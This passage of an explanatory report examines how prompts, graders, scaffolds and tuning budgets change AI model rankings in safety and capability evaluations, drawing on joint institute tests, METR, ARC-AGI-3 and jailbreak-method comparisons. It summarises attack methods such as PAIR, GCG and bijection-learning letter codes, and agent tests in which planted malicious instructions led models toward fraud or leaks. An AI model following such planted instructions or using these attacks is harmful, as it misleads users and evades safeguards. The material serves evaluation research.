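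When Zhang spread the twelve versions across three grading models, the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two swapped pairs. This design can't fully separate the effect of the grader from that of the wording. The study also had no human labels, so it can't show which version was most accurate. Sonnet graded its own replies as well as the other models' replies.

Gringras found that rankings were similarly stable when the instructions inside a scaffold were reworded but the number of calls stayed the same. Telling the six models to review their answers aggressively for bias lowered BBQ scores by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The models too often answered that nobody could tell, even when the passage gave the answer. Yet only one of the fifteen pairs of models changed order, with Llama overtaking GPT-5.2. Telling the models to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA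 scores by up to 18.7 points, and again only one pair swapped. In both tests, the largest changes were mainly in models already near the bottom, so they widened or narrowed gaps more often than they reversed them.

### Rewording the requests

Model rankings were less stable when the requests themselves changed form. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests in five forms. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers (lower is better), with ranks in brackets.

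| Form of request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 5.4 (1) | 7.6 (2) | 14.9 (3) | 15.1 (4) | 18.9 (5) |
| Paraphrase | 7.0 (1) | 7.3 (2) | 14.3 (5) | 13.2 (3) | 13.8 (4) |
| Chinese translation | 6.2 (1) | 13.5 (3) | 7.8 (2) | 15.1 (4) | 20.0 (5) |
| Mixed English and Chinese | 4.3 (1) | 7.3 (3) | 6.5 (2) | 15.1 (4) | 19.2 (5) |
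| Indirect question | 6.2 (1) | 8.4 (4) | 7.3 (3) | 10.8 (5) | 6.8 (2) |

GPT-4o ranks first in every form, but the order below it varies much more. The average tau over the ten pairs of forms is 0.52, so about a quarter of model pairs swap order between two forms. Many of these swaps could be due to chance, because a gap of 2 or 3 points means little with 370 requests.

The swap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to dismiss as chance. GPT-4o-mini was safer by 7.3 points in English and less safe by 5.7 in Chinese. However, the swap may partly reflect the 256-token limit that Zhou and colleagues set on every reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese than in English (59% versus 71%), but about a third of its Chinese replies were neither refusals nor usefully harmful. The limit may have cut some of these off before they reached any harmful content.

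DeepSeek-V3's rise from last place to second on indirect questions is also hard to interpret, because the model wrote those questions and may respond differently to its own phrasing. Even without that concern, its leads over the two models just below it were too small to support ranking it above them.

Random variation between replies doesn't explain why the form of a request mattered. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the models five times each, no request that had first received a safe answer later received an unsafe one. Across the five forms, between 5% and 13% of the requests answered safely in their original form received an unsafe answer in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original form and to 27.8% in at least one of the five forms.

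### Where the stable orders come from

Rankings tend to survive rewording when the models are far apart. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six capability tests and found that scores fell while the ranking of 34 models stayed fairly stable. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, roughly chance, to 87%, so most pairs of models could shift in score without swapping ranks. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, scores also shifted while the overall order stayed stable. Models with very different profiles kept their ranks, while similar models in the middle changed places.

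When models are more closely matched, the same amount of rewording changes more ranks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for the German public sector, compared 15 models under more and less specific prompts. The typical change in a model's overall score was 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, but the average tau on individual measures was 0.615, so about one pair of models in five swapped order. In the middle of the table, a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places.

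## What happens when other teams or other scaffolds run the same test?

Gringras, Zhang, and Zhou and colleagues each changed their own tests, mostly one part at a time. Separate teams' tests differ in many parts at once, often without the teams knowing it. Government institutes have studied how much these differences matter by running the same tests on the same models and comparing what they found.

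### One model, three institutes

In autumn 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) is still useful for its account of why their results differed, although the model is now old.

One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. The US team scored 96.4%, the UK team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

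To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on how long the model could reason and to the code that extracted the final answer from each reply. After they fixed this, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

Faults like these don't show up in a table of scores. If the right answer is 42, the model may reason correctly but hit the length limit just before writing "42", or it may write "42 apples" where the scoring code expects a bare number. Both replies count as wrong, just as if the model couldn't do the sum.

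Reading an evaluation's transcripts can suggest whether the model, the length limit or the grading code caused the lost points, but the suspected cause still has to be tested. The institutes did this by aligning their methods, after which Singapore's score nearly matched the American one.

The pilot tested only one model, so it could not show a ranking reversing. But 6.3 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. A rival that scored 93% in the American setup would have ranked above Llama's score from Singapore's original setup and below its score from the corrected one. Using a single setup for both models would not fully remove the risk. Models differ in how long they reason and how they lay out their answers, so a parser can penalise one model more than another, as the first-letter rule did to Llama 4 Maverick.

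The institutes also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK team gave basic instructions and no examples, and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US team gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time optimising them for this test, and it got 82.7. (The score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains.)

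The prompts differed in several ways, so nobody can say how much of the 9.4-point spread came from the extra effort. Unlike Singapore's 89.9% on the maths test, which was a mistake that debugging removed, all three reading scores were valid results. Singapore AISI says that reporting the distribution of scores across prompting strategies is a way to characterise the model more fully.

### Two graders and nine languages

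The International Network's third exercise, the largest its members had run, tested AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a summary, *International joint testing exercise*, in July 2025. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, followed in January 2026, with contributors from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The report identifies the models only by letter.

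Half of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Model A (larger, closed weights) and Model B (smaller, open weights) each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

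Two language models, C and D, graded every run, and people graded the same runs without seeing the models' verdicts. On average, C disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of runs and D on about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for C and from 23% to 41% for D.

Many of the disagreements were about what counts as unsafe. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both model graders classified the request as benign. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed it for partly complying, while the model graders sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete. Both model graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

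According to the human labels, Model A was safer than Model B in every language, with average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. A grader equally lenient towards both models would narrow that gap but not reverse it. For example, if it wrongly passed a quarter of each model's unsafe runs and made no other mistakes, the pass rates would be about 60% for A and 42% for B.

Comparisons between similar scores are less reliable. With 156 tasks, a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks, and Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once. South Korea's team separately compared small and large versions of two model families, using only the model graders. The larger version usually had the higher pass rate, but in one family the smaller version did better on fraud. The team could not tell whether the larger model was less safe or whether the graders had mislabelled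 some of its failures.

The human annotators also found that a low pass rate didn't always mean unsafe behaviour. On the harmless tasks that risked a leak, Model B passed 48% in Mandarin but only 12% in English. Its English score was low mainly because its tool calls failed or it stopped halfway, which the scoring rules count as a failure. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks unfinished because they couldn't operate the tools, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

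### Which model did temperature affect?

The other half of the exercise measured hacking ability. Teams from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Intercode, which has 79 tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 harder ones. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The usual setup allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the teams then varied one setting at a time.

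The table shows the average success rates on Intercode under three prompts.

| Prompt | Model E (%) | Model F (%) | E's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.5 | 56.5 | 11.0 |
| With extra reasoning instructions | 62.0 | 55.6 | 6.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with one example | 62.8 | 50.8 | 12.0 |

Model E stayed ahead under all three. The extra reasoning instructions lowered E's score by 5.5 points and F's by only 0.9, a difference large enough to reverse a four-point lead. The teams had tried out the new prompts on Model E before choosing which to use on both models. That could have given E an advantage, but both chosen prompts lowered its score.

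Changing the temperature probably reversed the order, but the exercise's two accounts are inconsistent about which model's accuracy declined. UK AISI says Model F's accuracy declined as the temperature rose while Model E was largely unaffected. The full report repeats this in its closing findings, but its detailed analyses show the opposite. In the statistical model, E's accuracy declined significantly and F's did not. In a separate analysis of Intercode, E's average score fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the number of different tool calls it made more than doubled.

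The detailed analyses are more likely to be right, because they agree with each other and include an explanation. Model F's sampling settings limited it to the 64 most likely next tokens and excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability. Model E had no such limits, so a high temperature could lead it to choose much less likely tokens. The closing findings give no data of their own, so somebody probably swapped the letters E and F there.

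The effect on the ranking depends on which model was sensitive to temperature. If it was F, a higher temperature would only have increased E's lead. If it was E, a 39% fall would have left E below F's baseline rate of 56.5% unless E had started above 92%, and none of its scores in the table is near that. In that case, E probably ranked second at a temperature of 1.15, unless F also fell sharply. The reversal might not be due to the models, because F might also have declined under E's sampling settings. Readers can't check this by rerunning the test because they don't know which models E and F are.

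### Wasted tokens and broken tasks

Transcripts also helped explain how the two agents used their token budgets. When they failed Cybench tasks, Model E ran out of tokens about 81% of the time and Model F 19%. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens hardly raised E's success rate, although an evaluator who saw only how often each model ran out would probably conclude that E needed a bigger budget.

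Model E often repeated itself instead of making progress. In 55% of its runs, it wrote two consecutive pieces of reasoning that were nearly identical, compared with 4% for F. In one run, it repeatedly wrote that it was giving up but failed to do so. Model F tended to give up early, often with most of its tokens unused.

F might have ranked first with a much smaller token budget. Seah and colleagues estimated the effect of smaller limits by counting successes that had used more tokens than the limit as failures. On Intercode, F's success rate rose faster than E's and passed 50% with just 125,000 tokens. E overtook F only with a larger budget. The estimate is imperfect because an agent that knows its budget is small may work differently.

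Removing the agents' tool for running Python programs also affected token use much more than success. Without it, E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and F 120 times as many. The effect on success was not statistically significant, because the agents discovered that they could start Python from the command line. With a limit of 125,000 tokens, they might have run out before discovering this.

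The researchers then searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable", which suggest a fault in the test environment. They found such phrases in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. One task required a file from the internet that opened normally in a web browser but the agents' virtual machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it ten times out of ten. In another, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

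The gap between 13% and 40% is wide enough to matter for the ranking. At the baseline success rates in the table, the affected failures make up about 4% of E's attempts and 17% of F's. If all of these attempts had succeeded in a working environment, F would have led by about 74% to 72%. If they are excluded, E leads by about 70% to 68%. These figures are rough because the fault counts come from runs at a lower temperature.

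The first calculation almost certainly favors F too much. The affected tasks were still solvable by other routes, and F might have failed many of them anyway. A search for phrases also can't distinguish a broken environment from the agent's own mistakes. "Timeout" can appear because the agent wrote a slow program, and F called a tool that didn't exist in 33% of its runs, compared with 2% for E. A language model that scanned the transcripts for problems with the tasks found a broadly similar pattern for both models. Still, faults of this kind might account for most of the 11-point lead, which makes it look less secure.

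### Coding products against plain scaffolds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, has tested whether a specialised scaffold improves a model's results. It measures an agent's "time horizon" by giving the agent software tasks that human experts have also completed, then fitting a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

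METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. One is a version of ReAct, the simple loop that Gringras also tested. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, then several copies propose actions and several more rate them. Readers often objected that commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would do much better, since each company had optimised its agent for its own models.

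In a comparison published in February 2026, METR reran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code instead of ReAct, and GPT-5 with Codex instead of Triframe. It then resampled the data many times to see how much the results depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second suggests that Codex may have been slightly worse.

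METR has an interest in finding its own scaffolds adequate, but it took some care to avoid favouring them. It checked for technical faults by reading transcripts from tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own. Some of the failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also ran Claude Code with four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

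The commercial scaffolds may still have had a disadvantage. METR calls its adaptations of them rough, and expects that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could improve them moderately. The transcripts also suggest that a scaffold designed for conversation with a person isn't necessarily good at working alone, which may be why products that work well for programmers did no better here. GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, but these tests have no user.

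The comparison covers two changes of scaffold, each tested on one model, and both made little difference, so it doesn't show that the ranking of models would be the same with every scaffold. In a footnote, METR mentions preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. An uneven effect like this can reverse a ranking, though METR gives no figures for it.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model because a model can perform better with one scaffold than with another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it tries scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, fixes spurious failures, and then runs the main measurement on a separate, larger set. Its published ranking therefore compares models in setups chosen to suit each one, which may differ.

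An earlier METR evaluation shows that comparing results across scaffolds can be misleading. Using its own scaffold, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for the older GPT-5. With the Codex scaffold, the newer model's estimate was under an hour. Comparing that estimate with GPT-5's published result would have made the newer model look much worse. Part of the gap between the scaffolds may come from differences in the tasks, which weren't exactly the same.

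In the same evaluation, broken tasks did not affect the order of the models. METR read transcripts of failed runs and removed seven tasks it found to be problematic. This raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's by the same proportion.

### A puzzle benchmark with two leaders

On the capability test ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold mattered far more. The test consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, at first gave every model the same minimal scaffold, or "harness".

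ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it in July 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Sol's score surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so OpenAI looked through some of its attempts.

ARC Prize had already studied transcripts of earlier models on a large scale. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where the models went wrong. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits this work as its inspiration and agrees that Sol seemed slow and confused, but blames much of the confusion on the harness.

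The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time, though it could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

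The two organisations looked at the same sort of evidence and found different causes. Such evidence can be accurate and still mislead about the cause. OpenAI's explanation is more convincing because the score tripled when OpenAI changed the settings it suspected, although OpenAI also had an interest in blaming the harness.

The new score doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, despite the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, whereas Opus's 30.2% is an official score on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The public games appear to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them with the original harness and 7.8% officially. If Sol's new score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 22%, which is lower than Opus's.

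ARC Prize defended its standard harness as the fairest basis for comparison, but by September it was reporting results from two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard harness as comparing models through the same minimal interface, where each model has to decide what to write down and remember. The second setup, the "provider adapter", lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

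The adapter also made the reasoning effort setting almost irrelevant. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on this setting. At low effort it would have ranked below Opus 5, and at maximum effort it scored twice as high as Opus 5. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings.

In November the choice of setup changed which of two leading models came first. The table compares their scores.

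| Model | Standard harness (%) | Highest listed score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Astra's two scores come from an ARC Prize announcement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable's 79% comes from his post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable's higher figure appears in ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup. The setup was presumably the adapter for Anthropic's models, since the higher figure is almost 19 points above Fable's standard score.

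This is only half of a convincing reversal. Fable led by nearly 9 points with the standard harness, but Astra's lead in the other column is 2.3 points, close to the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by more than that between effort settings, and its best score was not at the highest effort. It is safer to say that the adapted setups erased Fable's lead than that they showed Astra to be better. (Effort settings can also decide close rankings elsewhere. Mowshowitz notes that Fable led one index of general ability at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals one step lower.)

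Comparing scores across the two columns is more misleading than using either column alone. With the same standard harness, the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was 55 points in two months, but comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% across columns makes it 92. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so anyone reporting the higher score could have included the lower one.

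Which column to use depends on the decision. The standard harness scores are more useful to a company that plans to run several models through its own simple interface, while the adapted scores are more useful to someone who will use each model in its maker's product. For a test of dangerous capability, the higher score matters more, because a determined attacker would also switch on the memory.

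## Which precautions from algorithm research carry over to safety evaluation?

Algorithm researchers protect their comparisons mainly by sharing test software, giving every algorithm the same tuning budget, holding back some problems for the final test, reporting results at a range of budgets, and publishing their code and outputs. Safety evaluators can take all of these precautions, but most work less well when a fallible grader produces the scores.

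### Shared software

Frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send the questions to the models, handle errors and log the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends them because a team that writes this code itself can easily introduce bugs. Adopting a framework takes modest effort, mainly to learn it and rewrite tests to fit.

Shared software removes accidental differences between teams, but it doesn't remove errors. If the three institutes that tested Llama-3.1 405B had used the same length limit and answer-reading code, either all three would have had Singapore's shortfall on the maths test or none would. A shared fault is harder to notice because it doesn't make the teams' scores differ. Shared software also leaves many choices open, including the template, the scaffold and the grader.

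Scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable either, as the ELKI timings showed for clustering algorithms. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to number each version of an evaluation and record which version of the code produced each result.

It also suggests comparing early results with the scores the developer reported, to detect models that a provider is serving in a degraded state. The Network advises doing this on the exploratory set, which it puts at two to five items, but a comparison on so few items will catch only gross faults. A model whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60% still has about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of five right.

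### Equal tuning budgets

The solver challenge ran automatic configuration tools for the same amount of time on every solver. A comparison of attacks could similarly use one program to search each attack's settings for the same number of trials. For models, the program could be a language model that rewrites the prompt, a method the International Network also mentions. The main drawback is the computing time, and a team with a new method has to use as much of it on the older methods as on its own.

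It's hard to say what counts as the same budget, though. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, both GCG and the fictional-scenario attack submitted one reply per request for grading. But GCG had first searched through 128,000 candidate strings (250 steps of 512 each), while the fictional scenario used a fixed template. The sensible unit for a budget is whatever limits the attacker of interest. Somebody attacking a public chatbot may lose the account after a few dozen tries, while somebody who has downloaded the model's weights is limited mainly by computing time.

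Equal budgets also don't account for work people did before the comparison. People may have spent months refining an attack's default prompt, as they did with Clasp's 75 parameters.

Tuning can exploit a grader's mistakes, as it exploited the bug in Glucose. Such mistakes are harder to catch in safety evaluation, because a simple program can check a SAT solver's solution but nobody has an equally dependable program for checking whether a reply is really harmful. People therefore need to read a sample of a tuned attack's successes.

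### Held-out items

The International Network calls tuning on the same items that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends splitting the items into a handful for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result, to be used only once.

Setting requests aside for tuning can make the final result much less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests, two attacks each succeed on about half of them, and an evaluator keeps 25 for the final test. If the two sets of results are independent, the gap between the attacks would have to reach about 28 percentage points to stand out from chance. With all 100 requests, about 14 points would be enough. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large collection doesn't need as large a share for tuning.

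Testing on held-out requests doesn't correct for a bad grader. If tuning has found a style of reply that the grader wrongly counts as harmful, the grader will probably make the same mistake on the held-out requests. The final test therefore also needs human labels or a different grader. Attacks like GCG search for a new string for each request. That search is part of the attack, so it has to run on the test requests. Only general settings, such as the number of steps, can be tuned on separate requests.

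Held-out items also have to stay secret, or developers may train on them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

### One setup for everyone, or the best setup for each

The main dispute is whether competitors should all get the same setup. Supporters of a fixed setup, such as ARC Prize's standard harness, want scores to differ only because the models differ. A fixed setup also costs little and prevents anyone from winning by tuning harder.

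But a fixed setup isn't neutral, because people often develop it by testing it on one particular model. Gringras built the scaffolding tests mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, and the teams in the International Network's hacking tests tried their new prompts on Model E first. A setup can also penalise a model for reasons that would never arise in normal use, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol when its reasoning was deleted.

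Supporters of individual setups want to know what each model can do when it is used properly, but the resulting scores depend on who did the tuning. A developer knows its own model well and can spend months on an adapter, while an outside evaluator with ten models to test may have only a few days for each. Models with no company to write an adapter for them are likely to fare worst.

Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by fixing the tuning procedure instead of the setup. Every competitor gets the same search program, budget and tuning items, and uses the settings the search finds. The solver challenge worked this way. Fixing the procedure doesn't settle how large the budget should be, and if a language model writes the prompts, they may suit models from its own family.

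Whether to tune the setup for each model should depend on what the evaluation is for. A test of dangerous capability should use the best setup anyone can find for each model, because the most serious mistake is to miss something the model can do. If the results also have to rank the models, the evaluator needs to put equal effort into tuning each one and should publish the scores from a fixed setup alongside the tuned ones. Readers could then use the gap between the two to judge how much the ranking depends on tuning.

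To compare red-teaming methods, evaluators should use the same target model, requests and grader, and give each method the same tuning budget. They can't give every method identical settings because the methods have different parameters, such as string length in GCG and the number of conversation rounds in PAIR.

Measurements of tendencies need a representative sample of prompts and system instructions, as the sycophancy example showed, so neither approach suits them in its pure form. The evaluator should choose the sample without looking at the scores, and should usually give every model the same one. But if companies run the models with different system instructions, a buyer choosing between finished products should test each product with its own instructions.

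### Many settings instead of one

Attack papers usually report results for a few settings of the new method and compare them with a single setting of each older one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) want researchers to list every setting they tested, with its success rate, and to add two summary measures. Like the specification curve Gringras used, this fuller reporting shows whether a result depends on one convenient choice.

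Their Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average one:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

It is 0 if every setting works equally well, and close to 1 if one works and the rest fail. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks:

UC = requests broken by at least one setting / all requests.

Suppose somebody tries three versions of an attack on the library chatbot, using ten questions about the endings of novels. Version A gets the ending on questions 1 to 6, version B on questions 5 to 7, and version C only on question 8. The success rates are 60%, 30% and 10%, with a mean of 33.3%, so VSM is (60 − 33.3)/60, or 0.44. Together, the versions succeed on eight of the ten questions, so UC is 80%.

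Maple and colleagues calculated both measures for two attacks, using 100 harmful requests and the HarmBench classifier as grader. They ran PAIR, in which a second model refines the request, with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of refinement. The other attack, bijection learning, uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a letter code and then makes the request in that code. They ran it with 36 settings, which differed in the number of examples and in how many of the 26 letters the code left unchanged. The table shows the results for the model Mistral-7B.

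| | PAIR | Bijection learning |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tested | 9 | 36 |
| Best success rate | 69% | 81% |
| Mean success rate | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| VSM | 0.425 | 0.803 |
| UC | 88% | 100% |

Bijection learning ranks first by its best setting and PAIR ranks first by the mean. A team that used bijection learning as a baseline and picked one setting without much thought would probably have found it very weak. The high VSM is a useful warning of this. (The 12-point lead at the best settings is less secure, because it is the best of 36 results on only 100 requests.)

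The full grid of results is more informative than either summary. Bijection learning reached 81% with one teaching example and a code that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the requests were not encoded. None of the 30 settings with a working code exceeded 28%. The headline rate may therefore reflect how readily Mistral-7B answers plain requests more than any effect of the code.

VSM also depends on which settings researchers include in the average. PAIR's VSM of 0.425 is high mainly because the average includes attacks with one or two rounds. If only three-round attacks are counted, the three templates average 59%, and VSM falls to 0.14. A team could therefore make its attack look dependable by leaving out the settings where it failed.

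It is better to treat the number of rounds as a budget and report a separate result for each value. PAIR's best template succeeded on 24% of requests after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. Reporting these results for every method shows the budgets at which one method overtakes another. This often takes little extra work, because researchers can estimate the results for small budgets from the logs of a longer run, as Seah and colleagues did for the hacking agents. The results give no direct evidence about budgets above the largest one tested.

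Another weakness of UC is that it rewards repetition. Maple and colleagues interpret UC as evidence that different templates break different requests. After one round, PAIR's three templates had success rates of 19%, 17% and 24% on Mistral-7B, and together they broke 48% of the requests. Three independent attempts with those success rates, each equally likely to work on any request, would break about 49%. Running one template three times might have done about as well, so a fair test of whether varied templates help would include that as a control.

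Testing more settings, like making more attempts, also increases the chance that the grader will count a failure as a success. UC is therefore comparable between attacks only if they had similar numbers of tries and people have checked some of the successes.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance calls for evaluators to record their tuning, and in Europe it also sets a minimum standard, but none of it appears to require equal tuning effort for each competing method.

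The main American document is *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft of voluntary practices that NIST released for comment in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing an evaluation, which include comparability and performance optimisation, NIST's name for elicitation. The dispute over setups is between these two principles. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, which show how much a score changes with the settings, and encourages evaluators to release transcripts. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions a rule on equal tuning.

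The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. In their tests of 14 models, agents often coped with broken tools but failed when somebody rephrased the instructions. They propose varying the wording and running each task several times; they ran each one five times. This would show whether a ranking is stable, but not whether one competitor had received more tuning than another.

A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations build assessments for their own needs. That may suit a hospital or a bank, but two organisations that follow it shouldn't expect comparable scores.

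The International Network's guidance comes closest to dealing with unequal tuning. The Network asks evaluators to document every change they make during tuning, along with its reason and effect, and to record the settings they discarded. If evaluators keep such a log for each model, readers can see that one model's prompt was revised forty times and another's twice. But the Network doesn't say that such a difference would be wrong. Its guidance also leaves out measurements of tendencies and red-team testing, where the parallel with algorithm comparisons is closest. In their joint test of agents, the Network's members mainly wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

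The EU has the most demanding standard for elicitation. It applies to developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which may include better scaffolds, extra computation, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Their effort must match both what people who might misuse the model could manage and how the developer expects customers to use it.

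This standard guards against too little tuning, which is the right concern for dangerous capabilities because a developer benefits if its own model scores low. In a comparison of attacks, the usual risk is that the older methods used as baselines get too little tuning, so a minimum standard would help only if it also covered them. Two developers that sign the code could also both meet the minimum and still differ a good deal in tuning effort.

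### Who gets to see the code and outputs

Publishing code and outputs lets other people find mistakes that aren't visible in a score. They can also apply a different grader to the saved replies without running the models again. The International Network asks evaluators to keep both the model's and the grader's logs, along with the templates and settings. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers describe using transcripts to check how agents behaved on a customer-service test. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which weren't visible in the final scores.

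Full publication causes serious problems in safety evaluation, however. Transcripts can contain working attacks and harmful instructions, and test items are no longer held out once they are published. An alternative is to let trusted outsiders inspect the material, much as the government institutes did when they exchanged logs to debug the maths test together.

Two leading developers have begun to allow something like this. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The six evaluators have company equipment and office space and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access should let them read templates, scaffolds and grading code and question the people who wrote them.

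It may not be enough for outside evaluators to tell the public what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A scaffold that gets unusually good results from a model could easily be redacted for the same reason. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An earlier and lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report.

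OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

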